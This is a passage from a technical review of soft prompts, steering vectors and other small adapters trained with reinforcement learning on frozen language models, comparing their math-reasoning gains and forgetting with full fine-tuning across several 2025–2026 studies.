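Only one experiment trains soft prompts on the same model with both rewards and example solutions, and rewards work much better. The soft prompts still have lower single-answer accuracy than a fully retrained model, and the gap is widest on the largest model. The gap is probably not caused by having too few parameters, because other researchers have come close to full training with similarly small sets of vectors, placed either inside the model's layers or in the prompt.

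### How a reward reaches the soft prompt

At each step, the frozen model takes a soft prompt P and a question x and samples several solutions. As in INTACT's second stage, GRPO turns each solution's reward r into an advantage A by subtracting the mean of the group's rewards and dividing by their standard deviation.

Suppose the model samples four solutions and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If three were correct, the wrong one would get −1.73 and the others 0.58 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. Some papers, including *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), give wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0,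 but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages.

Training then moves P in the direction

Σ A_i × ∇_P log p(y_i | P, x)

which makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. GRPO also clips the update, so that no single step changes the model's behaviour too much. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, points out that the gradient takes the same path back through the frozen layers as in LoRA, but LoRA has something to train at every depth, while a soft prompt has only one trainable point at the far end. The soft prompt therefore saves the memory for weight gradients and optimiser records, but it doesn't avoid the backward pass.

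Supervised training trains the prompt to make the model imitate solutions it might never write on its own, while RLVR only shifts probability among solutions the model already writes sometimes. This is much easier for a small adapter, but it requires the model to succeed occasionally. If each solution has a 1% chance of being correct, 96% of groups of four contain no correct solution and provide no training signal.

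### IMAX's pool of strategies

RLVR tends to make a model's solutions more alike, which reduces the chance of finding new correct ones. To counter this, Xu and colleagues (the IMAX team, not the SoftCoT team) train several soft prompts for the same frozen model. Each prompt has 32 vectors, initialized from the embeddings of a written strategy. GPT-5.4 wrote eight strategies, such as introducing variables and solving equations, splitting the problem into cases, or looking for an invariant. The main experiments use the first two, and the model answers every question with each prompt in a separate GRPO group.

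Without further pressure, both prompts could end up producing the same kind of solution. IMAX therefore trains a classifier q to guess which prompt z produced a solution y, and adds a bonus to the reward:

reward = r + 0.01 × log q(z | x, y)

The classifier is a small layer on top of the frozen model. The model processes the question and solution again without the soft prompt, so the classifier has to infer which prompt was used from the text alone. The bonus is 0 when the classifier is certain and right, and 0.01 × log 0.5 ≈ −0.007 when it can only guess between two prompts. Maximising the average of log q raises a lower bound on the mutual information between prompt and solution. This mutual information is zero if the solutions don't depend on the prompt.

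GRPO's normalisation can magnify this bonus, which is small compared with a reward of 1. Take a group of four correct solutions, two of which the classifier attributes to the right prompt with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.5. The rewards differ by only 0.006, yet after normalisation the advantages are +1 and −1. The bonus therefore determines the advantages when the solutions in a group are all right or all wrong, but has little effect when the group is mixed.

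### IMAX and full-weight training

Xu and colleagues trained on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set and compared IMAX with GRPO applied to all the weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B is instruction-tuned, and the other two are base models, which have only been pre-trained. The "strategy text" column gives scores for using the written strategies without any training. All scores are percentages on MATH-500.

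| Model and measure | Frozen | Strategy text | GRPO on soft prompts | IMAX | GRPO on all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Avg@4 | 32.85 | 34.35 | 34.80 | 42.30 | 47.55 |
| Qwen3-4B, Avg@4 | 30.00 | 27.50 | 43.45 | 50.45 | 59.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, Avg@4 | 33.65 | 33.60 | 40.20 | 41.00 | 65.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pass@4 | 49.60 | 50.20 | 49.40 | 60.00 | 60.20 |
| Qwen3-4B, Pass@4 | 52.00 | 51.20 | 57.60 | 69.20 | 69.20 |
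| Qwen3-8B, Pass@4 | 58.60 | 59.80 | 66.40 | 67.20 | 74.20 |

Full-weight training leads in Avg@4 by 5.3 points at 1.5B, 9.4 at 4B and 24.3 at 8B. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions, so the lead is uncertain at 1.5B and clear for the larger models. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

IMAX achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full-weight training at 1.5B and 4B, but less than a quarter at 8B, where it scored lower than it had at 4B. Something probably went wrong in the 8B training run, since the frozen 8B model was slightly better than the 4B one. Xu and colleagues list a single learning rate, which may not suit every model. It is therefore too early to conclude that soft prompts fall further behind as models grow.

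The gaps in Pass@4 are much narrower, at 0.2, zero and 7.0 points. On GSM8K, IMAX leads in Pass@4 on all three models by 0.9 to 2.7 points, but trails in Avg@4 by 6.7 to 12.8. Pass@4 favors the pool because two of its four answers come from each strategy, while the retrained model produces all four in the same way. With more than four answers per question, IMAX overtook full-weight GRPO on MATH-500 for the 4B model.

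On the hardest problems, full-weight training does better even in Pass@4. Of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025, with four attempts at each, the frozen 8B model solved 7, IMAX solved 6, and full-weight GRPO solved 18.

The AMC competition scores are less trustworthy. Xu and colleagues write that GRPO on soft prompts raised the 1.5B model's Pass@4 from 46.04% to 69.22%. But both their results tables give 46.04% as the score for full-weight GRPO and 68.22% for the frozen model, so the soft prompts gained only 1 point. In the tables, full-weight GRPO also lowered the 4B model's AMC score from 54.13% to 16.76%, although it greatly improved the MATH score. A mismatch between the model's answer format and the scoring program seems a more likely cause of the drop than a sudden loss of skill. Where AMC scores did rise with soft prompts, the written strategies account for most of the gain. At 8B,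 the strategies alone raised Avg@4 from 18.58% to 31.15%, and IMAX reached 32.42%.

Training IMAX took a sixth to a third as many GPU-hours as full-weight GRPO. GPU-hours fell by much less than the number of trainable parameters because the model still has to generate all the sampled solutions.

### Rewards compared with example solutions

For the 1.5B model, Xu and colleagues also trained one soft prompt on example solutions. It scored 28.5% ± 1.4 (standard error) on MATH Avg@4, below both the frozen model (32.85%) and one soft prompt trained on rewards (40.3% ± 1.8). Its Pass@4 was higher than the frozen model's, at 54.8% against 49.6%. With the supervised prompt, the model solved more questions at least once in four attempts, but fewer of its attempts were correct overall.

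The same ablation suggests that IMAX's pool contributes less than the table implies. With only one prompt, the classifier has only one option, so the bonus is always zero and the method reduces to plain GRPO. One prompt scored 40.3% and two prompts with the bonus scored 42.30%, a difference smaller than its standard error of 2.6 points. Two prompts without the bonus scored only 34.80%, so the bonus may mainly repair a problem caused by training two prompts at once.

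Adding the bonus to two prompts raised MATH Avg@4 in all six comparisons, three with GRPO and three with a variant called DAPO. At 1.5B it added 7.5 points with GRPO and 0.9 with DAPO, but at 8B it added 0.8 with GRPO and 6.5 with DAPO. The gains are probably this irregular because results vary widely between training runs, and repeated runs would measure that variation.

### Steering vectors inside the layers

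A steering vector is a trained vector s_ℓ that is added to the hidden state at the end of layer ℓ, at every position:

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + s_ℓ

This method acts inside the layers and takes up no positions in the sequence, so it is not a prompt-side adapter. Its effect resembles the constant push that a single prefix vector gives to an attention head, but it takes no attention away from the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, it needs 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters, which is about 0.0016% of the model and the same number as a 32-vector soft prompt.

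Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors on rewards in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. In the first version of the paper, they trained on GSM8K and MATH separately, using four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On the dataset used for training, steering scored 1.6 to 6.6 points below full training in six of eight cases. It tied on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored 6.9 points higher on MATH with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Rank-4 LoRA also beat full training in the latter case, by 9.2 points, so the full-training baseline was probably weak. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings.

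The final version used DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and six test sets, including AIME and MATH-500. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, in *Think small*, a poster on this work, give the average scores:

| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
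| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Steering stays within a point of full training on six of the seven models, but on the Llama base model it recovers only about two-thirds of the gain. In their abstract, Sinii and colleagues conclude that "millions of adapter weights are unnecessary" for this kind of reasoning. That conclusion fits the Qwen results better than the Llama ones.

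Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained the vectors one layer at a time to study how they work. Full training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 14.3% to 43.8%, with answers sampled in proportion to their probability. A single vector of 3,584 numbers in layer 14 reached 40.0%, achieving 87% of that gain.

A vector in the last layer achieved about half the gain. Its effect was to make the model more likely to begin its solution with the word "To". Adding "To" to the prompt of the untrained model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", with a weaker effect. The vector in Qwen's second-to-last layer had a larger effect and worked mostly through the feed-forward network, leaving the attention pattern almost unchanged. The limits on a prefix's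 control over attention may therefore matter little for this kind of improvement.

### Training without correct answers

*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) uses no correct answers in training. The model samples 32 to 64 solutions to each question, and each solution gets a reward of +1 if its answer matches the most common one and −1 otherwise. GRPO uses these rewards to train one vector in each of 28 layers, 100,352 parameters in total.

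Majority voting gives good labels only if the correct answer is the model's most common one. Let Δ be its lead in probability over the next most common answer, G the number of samples and K the number of possible answers. Vakada and colleagues show that the vote is wrong with probability at most

(K − 1) × exp(−GΔ²/2)

With ten possible answers, a lead of 0.5 and 64 samples, this is 0.3%. When the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the error. In a test with photographs, the trained model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between two people, though the untrained model had also got all 49 wrong.

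They trained on the 500 questions of MATH-500 and tested on the same questions. The spread is over three training runs.

| Training on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| None, majority vote at test time | 73.40% ± 0.69 | 65.53% ± 1.27 |
| Vectors, majority labels | 76.67% ± 1.57 | 79.50% ± 0.70 |
| Vectors, correct labels | 75.47% ± 1.21 | 77.27% ± 0.70 |
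| All weights, majority labels | 77.00% ± 0.53 | 83.80% ± 0.28 |
| All weights, correct labels | 87.93% ± 0.99 | 85.13% ± 1.33 |

Correct labels improved full training on Qwen2.5-7B by 10.9 points but did not help the vectors. However, those labels were the answers to the test questions, so the fully trained model could have raised its score by memorising some of them. The rows with majority labels are a fairer comparison, and in them the vectors trail full training by 0.3 and 4.3 points. The vectors needed 16 to 18.5 times fewer GPU-hours than full training.

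To check whether the vectors had only adapted to the 500 questions, Vakada and colleagues tested them on 4,500 other MATH problems. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 75.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They don't report this test for full training.

Parameter count predicted scores poorly. On Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA with exactly as many parameters as the vectors scored 69.27% with majority labels, and LoRA with 20.2 million scored 75.60%, both below the vectors. Another method of the same size as the vectors, with two small linear maps in half the layers, reached 73.93% during training but finished at 67.00%, with a spread of 12.76 points between runs.

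Vakada and colleagues attribute such differences to how much of the full gradient falls on the trainable parameters. They trained single vectors of the same size in nine different layers, and accuracy ended higher in the layers where more of the gradient fell on the vector (rank correlation 0.92). This may be relevant to IMAX, since even a large enough soft prompt can be hard to train if little of the gradient reaches it in a useful form.

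### Copying an RL-trained model into a soft prompt

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, separate what a soft prompt can express from what reinforcement learning can find. They take a model that its developers have already trained with reinforcement learning, sample its solutions and keep the correct ones. They then go back to the frozen model from before that training and fit a soft prompt of 256 vectors to those solutions, with an ordinary supervised loss. The measure of success is

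recovery = (score with prompt − frozen score) / (RL-trained score − frozen score)

Recovery was at least 90% in 22 of 23 settings, with models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. The recovery ratio is unreliable where reinforcement learning achieved little. The highest ratio, 200%, comes from a gain of 2.6 points on 89 tasks. Zhang and colleagues also report the best of the prompted scores they evaluated, which slightly favours the prompt. The table lists the settings in which reinforcement learning gained more than ten points, except one where the prompted model also received the RL-trained model's guesses about where the software bugs were.

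| Frozen model | Task | Frozen | With soft prompt | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO | Mathematics | 42.97% | 60.13% | 60.72% |
| Eurus-2-7B-SFT | Mathematics | 36.06% | 49.91% | 49.63% |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B-SFT | Mathematics | 63.68% | 82.28% | 83.01% |
| GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B-SFT | Mathematics | 76.53% | 89.67% | 90.21% |
| Qwen3-Swallow-30B-A3B-SFT | Mathematics | 72.91% | 86.23% | 86.25% |
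| Nemotron-Cascade-8B-SFT | Programming | 55.73% | 69.56% | 69.39% |
| Qwen3-32B | Software repair | 24.90% | 45.65% | 44.05% |

A soft prompt can also help with competition problems, which the ReasonCACHE experiments left in doubt. On AIME 2024, with 64 answers per problem and up to 32,000 tokens per answer, a prompt raised a 4B model's score from 55.94% to 80.89%. The RL-trained model scored 81.77%. This is strong evidence that vectors at the start can keep their influence over a long solution.

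Prompt length is unlikely to explain IMAX's shortfall. Zhang and colleagues recovered 90.0% of GPT-OSS's mathematics gain with 32 vectors, the same number IMAX uses, and 93.1% with 256. A good prompt is probably hard to find by trial and error. However, the starting models also differ, since most of those in the table had already had supervised training before reinforcement learning, while IMAX's 4B and 8B models had not.

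These results also change how to read IMAX's supervised ablation, where a prompt fitted to example solutions did worse than no prompt. Zhang and colleagues also use a supervised loss, but their solutions come from a close relative of the frozen model, so they resemble what the frozen model might write. The origin of the solutions seems to matter more than the choice between supervised learning and rewards. Their method still requires full reinforcement learning, though, to train the first model.

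### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

According to the elicitation hypothesis, RLVR mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, which gives it a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If training raises the rate to 90%, the model seems to have learned a new skill, but it has only become more likely to produce a solution it could already find. A small adapter could make that change, because it doesn't have to store any mathematical knowledge.

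Several results support this. Label-free training raises accuracy on MATH-500 by more than 20 points, even though it gives the model no information about the correct answers. Simple changes without training also achieve much of what reinforcement learning does. Sinii and colleagues' untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% with random sampling and 24.8% when it always chose the most probable token. Adding "To" raised this to about 35%, compared with 43.8% after full training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the most probable token achieved two-thirds of the full-training gain.

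Reinforcement learning may raise scores partly by teaching the model the required answer format rather than by improving its reasoning. In the first steering paper, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.08% on GSM8K before reinforcement learning, where the reward required the answer to appear inside a particular LaTeX command. An 8-billion-parameter model can solve more grade-school math problems than that, so some of its improvement to 70.36% must come from learning the format.

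The success of small adapters does not prove the elicitation hypothesis. Sinii and colleagues use the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has. If that is wrong, matching full training with steering vectors is weak evidence about where the ability came from. Sparse rewards can also produce new skills given enough practice. For example, programs have learned chess and Go from only the rules and the results of their own games. A direct test would be to sample the untrained model hundreds of times on the problems that only the trained model solves. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which the untrained model catches up with or overtakes the trained one as the number of attempts grows, which favours elicitation. Their own results are harder to judge. At 8B, full-weight GRPO solved 18 AIME problems and the frozen model solved 7, but four attempts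 are too few to rule out a rare existing ability.

Elicitation is a good explanation for the Qwen results, where the frozen model often has most of the necessary mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that the GPT-OSS prompt made the frozen model check its intermediate results more often, and closed 86.8% of the gap between its token predictions and those of the RL-trained model. Written instructions to check more often closed at most 2.1%. The prompt evidently elicited an ability the frozen model already had, which written instructions did not bring out in the same way.

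## Does freezing the weights prevent forgetting?

Freezing the weights guarantees that turning the adapter off restores the original model, but the model may still lose other abilities while the adapter is on. Few studies have measured this, and their results range from no visible loss to the complete loss of an old skill.

### With the adapter off

The guarantee follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. It also holds for LoRA, as long as the update BA stays separate from the original weights.

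A developer who fully fine-tunes a model can also switch back to the original by keeping a copy of its weights. At two bytes per number, a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 gigabytes, while a soft prompt of 100 vectors takes up less than one megabyte. Compared with keeping both copies, freezing the weights therefore saves only storage and switching time. Those savings are valuable on a server that handles many tasks, but they do not show whether a model can keep its other abilities while using new mathematical training.

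Gupta and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 7B before and after full fine-tuning on MetaMathQA, using three benchmarks that have little to do with mathematics. TriviaQA asks factual questions, PIQA asks which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. Accuracy fell substantially on all three, although the paper shows the drops only in a bar chart. The chart omits the prefix and LoRA because removing either one restores the base model's scores.

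This comparison tests the adapted model without its prefix, which removes the effect of its new training, while the fine-tuned model keeps its own. A like-for-like test would keep the mathematics prefix in place for the trivia questions. The result is hard to predict because the prefix takes a share of the attention on any subject but was trained only on mathematical text.

Gupta and colleagues also suggest that users could combine several prefixes without catastrophic forgetting, because the model's weights don't change. But the combined prefixes would all be active at once, so they could still interfere with each other.

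### Is every drop in accuracy forgetting?

Forgetting usually means getting worse at tasks that the new training didn't cover. In the SoftCoT paper, Xu and colleagues conjecture that it also explains why their fine-tuned models did worse on the tasks they were trained on. They define forgetting more broadly, as a decline in earlier abilities after fine-tuning on new data. The drop fits this definition because the models could already solve many of these problems, but so would almost any harm caused by training.

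Poor training solutions are a plausible alternative explanation for lower accuracy after fine-tuning. In the INTACT experiments, Llama-3.1-8B tuned with LoRA scored lower on GSM8K than the frozen model after training on terse steps, but higher after training on full solutions. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy on this task.

An unsuitable learning rate, too many passes over a small dataset, or an answer format that the scoring program misreads could also lower the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy. Testing the model on unrelated tasks would help distinguish these explanations. So would asking it for longer solutions, because if its accuracy then recovers, fine-tuning has only changed how it answers by default.

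### Soft prompts can make a model worse at ordinary text

The most direct measurements of forgetting while a soft prompt is active come from experiments that taught models new words. In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) replaced real words in ordinary sentences with 100 invented ones, such as "glor" and "zorp". They trained seven models on 1,000 of these sentences and then measured the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. An increase of 0.69 in this loss means the model assigns, on average, half as much probability to each correct next token.

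| Model | Loss before training | Increase, full fine-tuning | Increase, LoRA | Increase, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini Instruct | 2.43 | 9.10 | 8.80 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.86 | 0.70 | 2.34 | 1.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.62 | 0.51 | 1.35 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.42 | 1.24 | 8.36 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.73 | 11.59 | 1.60 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.59 | 4.71 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
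| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.43 | 7.37 | 8.60 | 0.01 |

The loss rose in all seven models, by 0.01 to 2.19. The soft prompts must have been on during this test, because the weights were frozen and the loss would otherwise have stayed the same. The soft prompts raised the loss less than full fine-tuning did in five models, but more in the two smallest Llama models.

The figures for full fine-tuning probably exaggerate how much forgetting it usually causes. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with a loss of 14.3 on ordinary text, which is worse than the loss of about 11.9 it would have if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability. In the one experiment for which Pethkar and colleagues state the length of training, they made 100 passes over the sentences, which risks severe overfitting.

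Their experiments with real languages have the same problem. After training Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 Spanish texts, full fine-tuning raised the loss on English by 9.83, while the soft prompt lowered it by 0.03. But the fully fine-tuned model was also much worse at Spanish, with a loss of 5.56 against 3.45 for the soft prompt, so something had gone wrong in its training. These results show that a soft prompt can harm a frozen model's other abilities, but they don't reliably show how it compares with full fine-tuning done properly.

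### Following instructions after mathematical training

Xu and colleagues (IMAX) tested whether soft prompts trained on mathematics had side effects on instruction-following. They used IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They ran it on the model with the soft prompts in place, and on a model in which they had trained all the weights with GRPO. All scores are percentages.

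| Model and measure | Frozen | GRPO on soft prompts | IMAX | GRPO on all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Avg@4 | 37.75 | 37.11 | 36.78 | 35.26 |
| Qwen3-4B, Avg@4 | 26.94 | 31.93 | 30.64 | 29.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, Avg@4 | 27.26 | 33.60 | 30.59 | 31.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pass@4 | 52.31 | 53.60 | 53.05 | 50.28 |
| Qwen3-4B, Pass@4 | 48.80 | 51.39 | 51.57 | 43.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, Pass@4 | 48.06 | 54.71 | 51.57 | 47.87 |

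The standard errors are about 1.5 to 1.8 points for Avg@4 and 2.15 for Pass@4. For full GRPO, the paper reports standard errors of 0.00, which is impossible when a model passes some prompts and fails others. The true values are probably similar to the other standard errors.

IMAX caused no measurable loss of instruction-following. Full GRPO caused none in Avg@4 either, with scores falling by 2.5 points on the smallest model and rising on the other two. The largest drop under full GRPO was 5.55 points in Pass@4 on the 4B model, a little under two standard errors of the difference. The experiment can't show that freezing the weights prevented forgetting, because the fully trained models had so little of it.

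The 4B and 8B models are base models, so they had less of this ability to lose, and they may have improved for superficial reasons. On the 8B model, the written strategies used to initialise the soft prompts scored 30.87% Avg@4 without any training, slightly more than IMAX.

Xu and colleagues also report GPQA scores, which at first suggest a large loss. The frozen 4B model's Pass@4 was 68.69%, compared with 61.11% for IMAX and 52.53% after full GRPO. But all three had an Avg@4 of about 25%, which is what random guessing achieves with four options. Four independent guesses include the correct answer with probability

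1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68.4%

The frozen model's score is almost exactly this. The trained models were also guessing, but they repeated the same guess more often. The drop reflects less varied answers and is not evidence of lost scientific knowledge.

### How much does full fine-tuning usually forget?

An adapter's protection against forgetting matters less if ordinary fine-tuning causes little forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 30 pairs of models, each a model before and after some stage of further training, on 12 public benchmarks covering about 100 subject areas.

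A model can forget answers while its average accuracy stays the same. For example, if it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before training, then loses 15 of those correct answers and gains 15 new ones, its accuracy is still 70%. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the answers question by question, and define forgetting F as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards.

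Some of these changes come from guessing. If a question has k options and a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, its lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions, where a is its accuracy. The amount of apparent forgetting to expect from luck is then

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

With four options in the example above, this is 0.3/3 × 0.3 = 3%, so the corrected figure is 12%. Harmon and colleagues call a figure below 10% low, 10% to 20% moderate and above 20% high.

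Forgetting was low to moderate in most of the results. Training base models on reasoning, whether with example solutions or by reinforcement learning, brought large gains in mathematics and logic with generally low forgetting, although losses were moderate for general knowledge and high for questions about culture. In models that were already instruction-tuned, small training sets produced little gain or loss, while large ones had mixed effects that no single factor explained.

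Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was an exception and showed substantial forgetting in many subjects. Harmon and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that the model often failed to follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Their measure can't distinguish a lost fact from one the model no longer outputs when prompted, so the knowledge may still have been in the weights.

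These figures describe models that developers chose to release, usually after training on broad mixtures of data. Training on a single narrow dataset is likely to cause more forgetting, and Harmon and colleagues note that laboratory studies of continual learning often report it. The correction for guessing is also incomplete because they sampled answers at random, so even an unchanged model tested twice would get some questions right the first time and wrong the second.

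The type of training also matters. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own current answers, causes less forgetting than SFT. Its explanation is that the model's own answers are already fairly likely under the original weights, so learning from them changes its behaviour less than imitating someone else's solutions. This is consistent with the small side effects of full GRPO on IFEval. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from both kinds of training and did not separate them in their analysis, but the released models they compared also differ in data and scale, which could hide a difference between the two.

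*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA typically learned less than full fine-tuning in programming and mathematics but kept more of the model's ability in other areas. The paper tested the models with LoRA on. Being able to remove LoRA does not guarantee that a model keeps those other abilities while LoRA is on.

### Teaching a model a new operator

Forgetting is a greater concern when a model learns a series of skills, since each round of training can damage what the previous ones taught. Pethkar and colleagues also ran a small experiment that shows an extreme case. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to treat a token it had never used as a multiplication sign, with 1,000 examples such as "20 ⟨new token⟩ 26 = 520". They compared full fine-tuning, which changed all the weights, with embedding tuning, which changed only the new token's input vector of 3,072 numbers. That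 vector is in effect a soft prompt of length one in the middle of the question.

| Version | New operator | Ordinary multiplication | Addition | Addition answered with the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8% | 63.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.2% | 77.0% | 0% | 76.2% |
| New token's vector only | 81.4% | 63.7% | 100% | 0% |

After full fine-tuning, the model multiplied the numbers in addition problems instead of adding them, and it got the product right about as often as it did with the new operator. The correct answer to every training example was a product, so nothing in the data taught the model that the symbol between the numbers still mattered. A few addition problems in the training set would probably have prevented this. The experiment shows a risk of narrow training data, but it doesn't measure how much a typical fine-tuned model forgets.

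The perfect addition score after embedding tuning was measured without the trained vector, because addition problems don't contain the new token. A harder test would put both operators in the same problem and check whether the model still adds correctly when the trained vector is present.

### Neologisms

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Skill Neologisms*. A skill neologism is a group of trained vectors that the model reads like a new word. Users insert it wherever the skill is needed, as in "sort these numbers using ⟨SORT⟩". The researchers kept the model frozen and trained the vectors on examples that combine the new skill with skills the model already has.

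The main experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Berthon and colleagues first trained to perform simple operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each. They froze the model and taught it two new operations. One shifts the digits to the right, and the other, INV-POL, replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1. They left one old operation out of the training examples each time and tested whether the model could combine it with the new one. The scores below are for a 20-vector neologism trained on INV-POL and tested on problems with two operations.

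| Training examples contain | Add 1 | Subtract 1 | Sort up | Sort down | Copy | Odd to 1, even to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INV-POL alone | 0% | 0% | 15% | 6% | 99% | 95% |
| Up to two operations | 46% | 0% | 43% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Up to three operations | 88% | 86% | 73% | 80% | 89% | 91% |

In the first row, the frozen model with an adapter on failed every problem that combined adding 1 to each digit with the new operation. It had already learned to add 1, and its weights hadn't changed since. The pattern of scores suggests that it skipped the old operation. For the string 472, adding 1 gives 583, and INV-POL then gives 010. Skipping the addition gives 101, in which every digit is wrong. The only high scores in the row are in the last two columns, where skipping the old operation still gives the correct answer.

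This resembles the fully fine-tuned model that multiplied when asked to add. In both cases the training examples contained only the new skill, and the model learned to apply it regardless of the rest of the prompt. Freezing the weights limited the damage to prompts that contain the neologism, but fixing the problem within those prompts required more varied training examples.

Berthon and colleagues also compared neologisms with an ordinary soft prompt of the same size and rank-16 LoRA. All three were nearly perfect on combinations like those in training, but neologisms did best and LoRA worst with the omitted operation. LoRA may have overfitted, since it had about 2.9 million trainable parameters and each of the other methods had 17,920. Neologisms longer than 20 vectors also did worse on new combinations, which supports this explanation. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning.

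Two neologisms trained separately also worked together. When Berthon and colleagues combined both new operations in one problem, the model did much better with the neologisms than with up to 100 worked examples of each operation. They repeated the test in ordinary language with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training one neologism for each of two forms of argument, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism. In 50 requests with both neologisms in the prompt, GPT-5 judged that the model usually used both forms in a short text.

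One can combine separately trained LoRA updates without retraining by adding them to the same weights, and soft prompts by placing one after the other, though the paper argues otherwise. Both methods might work badly, but the experiments do not include either one for comparison.

*Reasoning with Neologisms* (Berthon and van der Schaar) extended the idea to reasoning about strings of characters, using both SFT and reinforcement learning. Naive fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting of earlier skills, while neologisms preserved them "by construction", which is again the adapter-off guarantee. Fine-tuned models were better at combining new skills with old ones, though their lead shrank as the models got larger. When combined with existing skills, neologisms trained by reinforcement learning performed as well as skills stored in the weights. This ranking differs from the earlier comparison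 with LoRA, so the advantage of neologisms in combining skills may depend on the task and on how the weights are trained.

### Choosing the right adapter

With a neologism, whoever writes the prompt chooses the skill, but a system that holds hundreds of adapters and receives unlabelled questions has to select an adapter for each one. The system also can't switch freely mid-conversation, because the model computes different hidden states for the text when a prefix is on. Turning the prefix off means reprocessing the whole conversation to rebuild the cache.

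Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026) built such a system for mathematics, called ELM, in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*. After answering a problem, ELM trains a soft prompt of 20 vectors, initialized from the problem's text. Training takes ten steps, each with eight sampled solutions, and uses majority-vote labels, as in the label-free steering experiments. ELM stores the soft prompt as a "memory" and trains a new one for the next problem, so no memory can overwrite another.

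For each new question, ELM retrieves the memory whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The model answers once with the memory and once without it. If the answers differ, a separate 7-billion-parameter verifier model scores both solutions and picks one.

Dorovatas and colleagues chose soft prompts partly because per-layer prefixes did worse. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the soft prompt scored 65% on AMC23 and 20% on AIME 2024, compared with 55% and 13.3% for the prefix. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the soft prompt scored 32.5% on AMC23 and the prefix 30%, a difference of one problem, and the two tied at 10% on AIME. They ran these tests without retrieval, trying each memory on the whole test set and reporting the best one, averaged over three seeds, so the scores are higher than a user could expect. ReasonCACHE found that prefixes beat soft prompts, but its prefix learned from about 400,000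 examples, while each memory here had ten training steps on one problem, so the two results don't contradict each other.

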